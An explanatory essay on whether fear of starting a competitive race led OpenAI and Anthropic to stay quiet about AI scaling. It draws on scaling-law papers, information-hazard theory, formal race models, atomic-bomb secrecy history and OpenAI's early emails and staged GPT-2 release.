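# Fear of speeding up a race as a reason AI labs stayed quiet about scaling

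## What is scaling, and what was there to keep quiet about?

Scaling means improving an AI model mainly by making it larger and training it with more data and computing power. Between about 2016 and 2023, some people at the AI company OpenAI, and later at its rival Anthropic, argued against publicizing how well this worked. They feared that the news would draw in competitors and start a race, meaning a competition in which developers cut safety work or act less cautiously because they fear that a rival will beat them.

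Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. OpenAI promised in its founding declaration, which Tech Policy Press quotes, that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". It announced GPT-2, a system that writes text, in February 2019, and a much larger successor, GPT-3, in May 2020. At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released the chatbot Claude in March 2023.

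### The scaling law

All of these systems are language models or run on one. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that start out random. During training, a program runs through a huge body of text, the training data, and at each point compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so almost any text on the internet can be used. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

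Researchers score a model by its prediction error, or loss. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. Researchers report the average loss over a large sample of text held out of training. A perfect guess has zero loss and a confident wrong guess has a high loss, so lower is better.

The last ingredient is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3 × 10²³. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3 needed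 around 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

Kaplan's team, most of them at OpenAI, trained a large number of models of very different sizes, the smallest with under a thousand parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, and measured the loss of each. The results fell on remarkably smooth curves. For compute, the curve is

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and $C_c$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data (about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days). A measured formula of this kind is a scaling law. To see what it implies, multiply the compute by ten. The loss then changes by a factor of $10^{-0.05}$, which is about 0.89, so it falls by 11 percent. With one petaflop/s-day the formula gives a loss of 2.66, and with ten it gives 2.37. In terms of probabilities, the model goes from giving the right token a typical chance of about 7 percent to giving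 it a bit over 9 percent.

That is a modest return on ten times the money, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The result was important because it was so regular. The same trend held across a hundred-million-fold range of compute, while design details that researchers had spent years on, such as how deep or wide to make the network, hardly mattered within reasonable limits. A company could therefore use cheap experiments to estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it.

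A lab could not tell from the predicted loss what a model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in the loss might conceal abrupt changes in ability, and GPT-3 partly confirmed this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 used nearly the same design as GPT-2, and that the loss departed at most slightly from the earlier trend over another two orders of magnitude of compute. But the larger model could pick up a new task, such as adding three-digit numbers or using an invented word in a sentence, from a few examples typed before the question. Participants in a discussion of GPT-3, summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

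The formula assumes that the developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan's team had no theory of why it held, and they expected the line to flatten eventually. They also seem to have got the division wrong. Their 2020 paper put most of any extra compute into model size, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

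### Why few people believed it

In 2019 the evidence for scaling was thin. Given a series of English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 could attempt the next translation, but its French was terrible. Amodei saw the start of something with no obvious limit, but he recalls in Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023) that others saw "a bot that translates really badly". According to an account in Machine Learning Times, many experts expected that models beyond a certain size would just memorise the answers to their training questions.

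Others thought that models needed to learn from more than text. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, argued that meaning depends on physical and social experience. They cited results on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters had scored within a few points of each other, all under 68 percent. An early version of their paper concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted the line to disagree with it and reported that GPT-3 scored 76 percent, or 86 percent when given some worked examples first. Bisk's team acknowledged the 8-point gain in their revised text but still thought that the returns were shrinking fast.

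The people who believed in scaling weren't certain either. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei says that in 2019 his own confidence was about 50/50. He claimed then only that scaling was much more likely to work than anyone thought.

In 2022, two years after OpenAI published its scaling results and GPT-3, many language researchers still doubted how far scaling could go. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in the field for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* and analysed 327 responses. A large majority rejected the idea that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field. That is a very strong idea, and one can reject it while accepting every number in the scaling law. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues held it.

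### What a lab could withhold

A lab in OpenAI's position could keep three things to itself: that scaling works, how to do it, and how far ahead the lab is. People who talk about "keeping quiet about scaling" often conflate these, but each has very different effects once it becomes known.

The idea that scaling works can be stated in one sentence, as OpenAI did in its GPT-2 announcement when it wrote that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". A rival who believed this could start spending on compute and data without any files or code from OpenAI. A company can delete a web page, but it can't make a rival's managers forget what they learned from it. That is part of why some people treated the idea as an information hazard, which is a true statement whose spread can do harm.

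Outsiders could also have found it for themselves, so it's hard to see how any one lab could have kept it secret for long. OpenAI noted in the same announcement that others had published similar hypotheses. Kaplan and colleagues added a footnote about another paper that made similar predictions and appeared after they had finished their work. The first measurements were cheap. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the group at OpenAI tracked these trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which he compared to an academic grant.

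It is harder, though, to convince people that scaling works than to say so. A trend across $10,000 models leaves open whether the trend continues for models that cost thousands of times as much, and the only way to find out is to pay for a big one. OpenAI alone paid for such a test with GPT-3, and it gave everyone else the answer by publishing the result (and the scaling law before it). The GPT-2 announcement had contained the same information in a sentence that many readers shrugged at, but a working model whose results they could see was much harder to ignore.

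Explaining how to scale a model takes more information than reporting that scaling works. With GPT-2, OpenAI released a small version of the model and a technical paper but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the parameter values learned in training). It said it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. OpenAI conceded that some researchers were technically able to reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

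Some of this know-how is easy to write down. The exponents in the scaling law fit in a few lines, and the GPT-3 paper has a table with the number of layers and the learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) for every model in the series. Much of the know-how is harder to convey on paper. One participant in the GPT-3 discussion compared training at this scale to running a particle accelerator, with separate teams for the experiments, the computing infrastructure and the algorithms. A rival who has read the paper still has to hire people for those teams and find out what breaks.

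Know-how also becomes outdated, which gives a lab more control over it. After 2020 several developers copied GPT-3's setup and trained on about 300 billion tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the resulting models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Released weights are a partial exception because nobody can recall the copies, but they are the weights of one model, and a lab that regrets publishing them can decline to publish the next set.

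The same split between the fact and the recipe exists today. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. When Patel remarked in 2026 that there was no publicly known scaling law for it, Amodei replied that Anthropic saw the same kind of steady gains as in ordinary training, and that other companies had published similar results for mathematics contests. So anyone can learn that scaling up reinforcement learning improves results, but how best to spend a given budget on it remains largely private.

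A lab's lead is the length of time it stays ahead of its nearest competitor. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had a first version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for roughly six months, partly because the company wasn't sure it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". During those months, a competitor could guess at Anthropic's position but had no product to measure it by.

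This sort of information loses its value quickly. A company can boast about one model and go silent about the next, and within a year its rivals will learn very little from the boast. Those rivals can be close behind. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading systems, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported. Outsiders can base such estimates only on models that the leaders have chosen to show, so the true gap may be wider.

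A single announcement tends to reveal more than one of these. When OpenAI published GPT-2's test scores and writing samples, it showed that a model more than ten times the size of its predecessor was much better, and roughly how advanced OpenAI's work was. Withholding the code and weights hid neither fact. It made GPT-2 slower to copy, which is a sensible aim for someone worried about spam but does much less to slow a race, because a competitor who has seen the scores already has a reason to start building.

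## How would publicity about scaling speed up a race?

The case for keeping quiet depends on five claims:

1. Most of the organisations that could afford to compete doubt that scaling works.
2. Publicity convinces them sooner than they would have convinced themselves.
3. Once convinced, they put serious money into large models.
4. With more competitors, or closer ones, developers become less careful.
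5. Developers would have used the lost time to make AI safer.

If any one of these is false, publicity does little harm, at least in this way. After ChatGPT came out, one forum writer made an extreme version of the argument, saying that while scaling was still little known, it was extremely risky and very unethical to do anything that might convince more people of it. The writer thought this ruled out almost any impressive AI project, and had opposed working on AI at all until scaling seemed to be widely known.

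The doubts that language researchers still expressed in 2022 fit the first claim. But the claim depends on the opinions of the few people who control budgets big enough to build a rival to GPT-3, and a survey of researchers is weak evidence of what they think. The claim also fails if those people didn't need such a strong belief in scaling to fund larger models. Other companies had trained models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 came out, and a company can keep taking such steps simply because the bigger model does better. In online arguments after GPT-3, people who took this view thought OpenAI had made large models arrive a few years earlier at most. Their opponents replied that a few years is a large part of the time left if very powerful AI is close.

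Publicity does not speed up a race if sceptics dismiss it, as many dismissed GPT-2, or if their own experiments would have convinced them at about the same time. It is hard to tell afterwards whether publicity made a difference. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, who worked on Germany's wartime nuclear research, later attributed his government's interest to news that the American military was funding atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that the US government had allocated no money for a bomb before the war began, so it is unclear what news he meant.

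A convinced organisation may still not spend. It may lack the money, chips or staff, see no product that would repay the cost, or simply be slow. In 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and sent its report to the United States. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) recounts how the head of the American programme filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. A physicist from the British programme flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he and an American colleague then lobbied in Washington until the government committed itself. It then spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

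Competition doesn't necessarily make developers careless. Governments could hold all of them to the same rules, customers could insist on safety, or the newcomers could be too far behind for the leader to worry about. The extra time gained by staying quiet would help little if safety researchers can't do much without more advanced models, or if the quiet lab spends the time making its own model bigger. Some people at the labs also expected computing power to build up during a delay, allowing a more sudden jump in AI capabilities later.

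### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. He defines an information hazard as a risk from true information that has spread or might spread. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the kind of information passed on. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. For a language model, the equivalent would be the weights or the training code. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. He added that showing that something is possible can make others more likely to try it.

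The most awkward category for an AI lab is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea does harm even though the idea is already public. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has countless possible methods to choose from and no easy way to tell which are best, so pointing out the promising ones shortens the search. A company choosing an AI strategy in 2019 had a similar problem, since it could have invested in robots, game-playing systems or any number of new network designs. Others had already published ideas about scaling similar to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's announcement could still have drawn such a company's attention to them.

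Published research can go unnoticed for years. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in a prominent journal. According to Ord, the Soviets found the article only three years later, after their spies had drawn their attention to plutonium.

The concept's weakness is that it doesn't indicate how large a hazard is. Almost any discussion of an idea draws some attention to it, and Bostrom didn't try to estimate how common or serious the various hazards are. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if there were no hazard, because ignorance is dangerous too. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and a company that profits from its secrets obviously has such an interest.

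Besides silence, Bostrom considered investing less in discovering the dangerous thing. He imagined a country far ahead in military technology, whose secrets leak faster the further ahead it gets. If it hurries, it gains no lasting lead and only brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. It might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same reasoning applies to a lab that keeps quiet about scaling while training the largest model in the world, because the model will become known sooner or later.

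### What the race models show

Bostrom also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, $n$ teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. It then chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

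A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

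Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team leads the next by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

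$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, it takes precautions of only 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival would have a reason to overtake it.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and can be careful, while weak teams cut safety to improve their chances. A reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when there are several teams and capability varies a lot. If teams don't even know their own capability, each assumes it has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly then improves its chances a little, but makes a disaster more likely in every case where it would have won anyway. When capability matters enough, the added risk outweighs the gain, and no team cuts safety at all.

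With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The percentages show which way each change pushes the risk, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure $\mu$ or $e$ for real companies. With two teams, more knowledge can increase the danger, but it doesn't always. When $\mu = 0.5$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 78 percent if the two teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know each other's too. In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a lab can't bring that about by keeping its results to itself.

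Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put it into a similar model of two competing states. If the states' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

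where the $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718 and no longer enmity. The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a better score brings victory. With $m = 1$, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning, barely better than a coin toss. With $m = 20$ it gives 88 percent, and cutting corners becomes much more tempting.

Information has a different effect when luck helps decide the race. If two states learn that they are level, they cut safety to get ahead, as in the earlier model. If they learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In their main example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at about $m = 6$. They expect races to be less decisive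 in early research and new fields, where by their account openness about capabilities is safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he then changed course, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The Soviets also boasted about their long-range missiles but revealed little about them. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. A lab that hides its progress may similarly lead rivals to overestimate it. However, the researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, and the cases don't test it.

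Both papers are about what competitors know of each other's strength. The labs' argument is mostly about organisations that haven't joined the race and might do so if they heard how well scaling worked. Neither paper models that decision. Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say they take entry into the race as given. The claim that "information increases risk" in these models therefore doesn't support keeping quiet about scaling.

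The table's five-team column is closer to what the labs feared. When every team's capability is public, adding teams always increases the risk because it shrinks the leader's margin. The average gap between the best team and the next is $\mu/(n+1)$, so going from two teams to five cuts it in half. But the model gives a new team the same chance of being strong as an old one, while a real newcomer usually starts behind. If it stays behind the runner-up, the leader's safety level doesn't change. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can even lower the risk. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against a larger field.

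How a laggard behaves as it catches up also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states racing for risky technology, a moderately hostile laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up is then dangerous, as the labs' argument assumes. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap between bitter enemies raises the risk.

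A scaling law could also make a race more dangerous by changing how decisive competitors believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with clear knowledge of how resources turn into success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to about a pound, so governments could hardly tell what their money would buy. As the estimates narrowed, the United States increased its spending, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the bomb, had cost 0.4 percent of national output. A formula that predicts a model's loss from its compute similarly helps a company estimate what its budget will buy. The comparison is loose, because a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better product or victory over a rival. But it suggests that the scaling law could have encouraged existing competitors to take more risks even if no new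 ones had joined.

### How much time can silence buy?

The models leave out time, which is mostly what the labs hoped to gain. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much time secrecy might gain them. Suppose a rival would take 24 months on average to discover on its own that scaling works, and that its chance of discovering this in any given month stays the same until it does. Its waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that it still hasn't found out after $t$ months is $e^{-t/24}$, where $e$ is again about 2.718.

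A lab could publish now, and the rival would know now. Or it could wait 12 months, in which case the rival learns when the lab publishes or when it makes the discovery itself, whichever comes first. On average, the secrecy delays it by

$$24\left(1 - e^{-0.5}\right) \approx 9.4 \text{ months}$$

This is less than 12 because there is a 39 percent chance that the rival finds out during the year.

With four such rivals working independently, the first makes the discovery after only 6 months on average. A year of secrecy then delays the first rival by $6(1 - e^{-2})$, or about 5.2 months. Two years would delay it by 5.9 months, so the second year adds only about three weeks, compared with almost six months if there were a single rival.

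The relevant figure depends on how a race starts. If one well-funded competitor becoming convinced is enough to start it, the lab has delayed it by 5.2 months. The lab has gained more if the danger grows with each competitor, because each of the four still learns 9.4 months later on average, and only one or two will have found out by the end of the year.

All of these figures assume that publication convinces a rival at once. If it has only a 50 percent chance of convincing a rival, and the rival otherwise continues towards its own discovery, the average delay for a single rival falls to 4.7 months. Leaks would reduce it further, as would rivals learning from one another. The delay in building may also be shorter than the delay in believing, because a company that buys chips for other reasons during those months could make up some of the lost time once it is convinced.

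No lab knows how long its rivals would take, and people who hold a secret can be badly wrong about this. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that in 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in complete secrecy. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the project, told Congress it might take six years, and the Soviets tested their first bomb after four.

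Ord estimates that key ideas leaked out of the American and British bomb programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. He concludes that an AI group can't count on building a powerful system first and then using its lead to make the system safe, so safety research has to happen alongside the rest of the work. A delay can still help, but only if somebody is ready to use the time.

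### Can silence give the secret away?

In 1939 and 1940, nuclear physicists tried to keep a dangerous idea from spreading by not publishing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, released a 72-page case study of the physicist Leo Szilard's part in this effort. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that Katja Grace wrote the case study to check whether Szilard had reduced the risk from nuclear weapons.

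Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because he saw its military uses. Over the next six years, only one other physicist is known to have had the idea. In January 1939, news spread that German scientists had split the uranium atom. Ord reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. The secret had lasted for years while physicists lacked a key discovery, but others worked it out almost as soon as they learned of fission.

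Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back his results, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published two papers in *Nature* that spring. The second showed that a chain reaction was feasible. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a weapons project followed. One group's refusal was enough to undermine the others' secrecy. The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year after the first attempt, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

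By then the lack of publications was itself noticeable. Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets realised the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. The best-documented case is Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover a form of fission. He noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission and concluded, correctly, that scientists in those countries were working on something in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin and urged him to act. The physicist Abraham Pais described the letter in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, published in Physics Today.

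It is much less clear that Flerov's deduction changed anything. Igor Golovin, who took part in the Soviet project, told a newspaper only that the letter may have played some role. According to a 1995 New York Review of Books article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, the letter probably would not have made a difference by itself, since Soviet spies had already obtained the British report on the bomb's feasibility.

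Even the stolen report had little effect at first. Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that it reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, but it grew slowly and became a crash programme only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

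Deleting published information can reveal more than never publishing it. In August 1945 the US government released an official account of the atomic bomb's development, intending to leave out certain details. One sentence mentioned a problem that could stop a reactor from working, and officials removed that sentence from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. Bostrom argues that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because people infer that whatever is hidden is valuable.

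Outsiders could normally learn less from an AI lab's silence than Flerov learned from the physicists'. He knew what the leading figures in his field should have been publishing, and they had few ordinary reasons to stop. A company has many commercial reasons to keep its research private, so a rival who notices a gap in its publications can't tell whether it is hiding a breakthrough, a failure or a product plan. OpenAI was unusual because it had promised to encourage publication, so people would notice if it stopped. Even then, they would have had to guess that it was hiding work on scale.

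Ord regards the fact that a bomb could work as one of the most important secrets. A government that spent too little would lose its money and get no weapon, so governments unsure of the cost held back. The gap in the journals gave Flerov grounds to write a letter, but Hiroshima proved that money spent on a bomb would not be wasted. GPT-3 came closest to providing that kind of proof for scaling.

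## What did OpenAI keep to itself about scaling, and what did it publish?

OpenAI's founders made plans for holding back research before they announced the organisation. On 20 November 2015, Altman proposed to Musk that the bylaws should require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. He wanted the researchers' contracts to mention the rule. Three weeks later, OpenAI told the public that it would encourage its researchers to publish. OpenAI (2024) released Altman's message and others from its early years while it was fighting a lawsuit by Musk, so it had a reason to pick messages that helped its case.

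### Emails and a memo

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, warned Musk by email that open-sourcing AI wouldn't solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court file. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered within the hour.

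Sutskever wrote that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. He argued that if this happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

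OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a March post to show that Musk had never expected the lab to give everything away. The quotation in the post's main text stops just before the remark about recruitment.

Sutskever had no secret about scaling to protect when he wrote the email in January 2016, though it is often treated as the start of OpenAI's silence on the subject. He worried that someone would copy OpenAI's methods, which is a different danger from a race between labs. Seven weeks later he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He expected talented people to supply them, and thought massive clusters of computers played "a less important role".

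By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and he told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, so a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to stay competitive. In July he proposed expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs (the chips that labs train models on) to 5,000. He also wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras.

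Even then, Sutskever thought several key ideas were still missing, and he wanted the hardware so that researchers could find them faster. OpenAI later practised scaling differently, building GPT-3 as an enormously larger version of a design that already worked. The 2017 emails are mostly about OpenAI's position and plans, such as how many chips it had and which supplier it hoped to secure. Almost any company would keep such details private, so their secrecy is weak evidence that OpenAI feared speeding up a race.

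The closest thing to a written secret was an internal document by Amodei called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he had argued in it that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things do. As he remembers it, he listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range of material
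4. how long the model trains
5. a training goal that can keep driving improvement at any size, such as predicting the next word or winning a game
6. and 7. techniques for keeping the calculations numerically stable, so that a very large training run doesn't break down

Amodei dates the document to 2017, but he may be a year off, because he also says GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. The document covered robotics and game-playing systems as well as language models. It contained the idea that scaling works, in a far more general form than OpenAI's later papers, and a rough checklist for scaling. A competitor who read it and believed it would have learned a lot.

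That doesn't prove Amodei kept it internal to prevent a race. People at companies write many memos they never think of publishing. The idea also reached the public through the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who published a similar argument, "The Bitter Lesson", in 2019. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power end up beating methods built on human expertise.

### What OpenAI told the public in 2018

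In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research at the time, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It added that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

The Charter also discusses racing, under a separate heading. OpenAI feared that the late stages of developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) could become a competitive race without time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter doesn't connect this passage to the one on publishing less. A reader could reasonably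 guess that fear of a race was among the "safety concerns", but OpenAI didn't say so.

A month later, Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute" on OpenAI's blog. They estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems since 2012 and found that the largest training runs had grown by a factor of more than 300,000. That is a doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes their comparison with Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, which would have given only a 12-fold increase over the same period.

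In the post, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Amodei and Hernandez wrote that in many areas more compute seemed to lead "predictably to better performance". They also explained why the trend could continue. They thought the largest training runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also already owned large fleets of chips for running finished models and could use some of them for training.

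"AI and Compute" was highly useful to a company deciding whether to spend more. Someone who took its trend literally would have prepared for larger models than OpenAI went on to build. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train, so a 300,000-fold increase by 2017 brings the total to around 1,700. GPT-3 used about 3,600 in 2020, only twice as much, when the trend would have implied several hundred times as much.

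Amodei and Hernandez said they went public because governments and developers needed foresight. They argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing AI safety and malicious use immediately. In a later addendum, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, since some of it was becoming so expensive. Warning everyone else also meant telling competitors about the trend. Amodei's views on compute were only partly secret, because he published a milder version of them in the post at about the time he wrote his memo.

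### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first applied the Charter's clause on publishing to GPT-2, citing it in the February 2019 announcement. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it introduced staged release, publishing a model in steps from smaller to larger versions, with time in between to watch for harm.

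| 2019 | Largest version public | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

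(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

OpenAI studied the kinds of misuse it had warned about, and four outside institutions analysed the GPT-2 models before their general release. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the models' text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied biases in the text, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the project, describes the pauses between releases as time for weighing risks against benefits. Nobody on the project studied whether the releases made competitors spend more, and none of OpenAI's four announcements gives racing as a reason for holding GPT-2 back.

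By November the case for withholding the last version was weak. In a Cornell study, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it couldn't know about every threat.

The staged release did little to keep others from building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. That month, a team at Brown University published a replication of the full model. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, two master's students with no experience of language modelling did much of the work, and Google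 provided the computing time, worth about $50,000.

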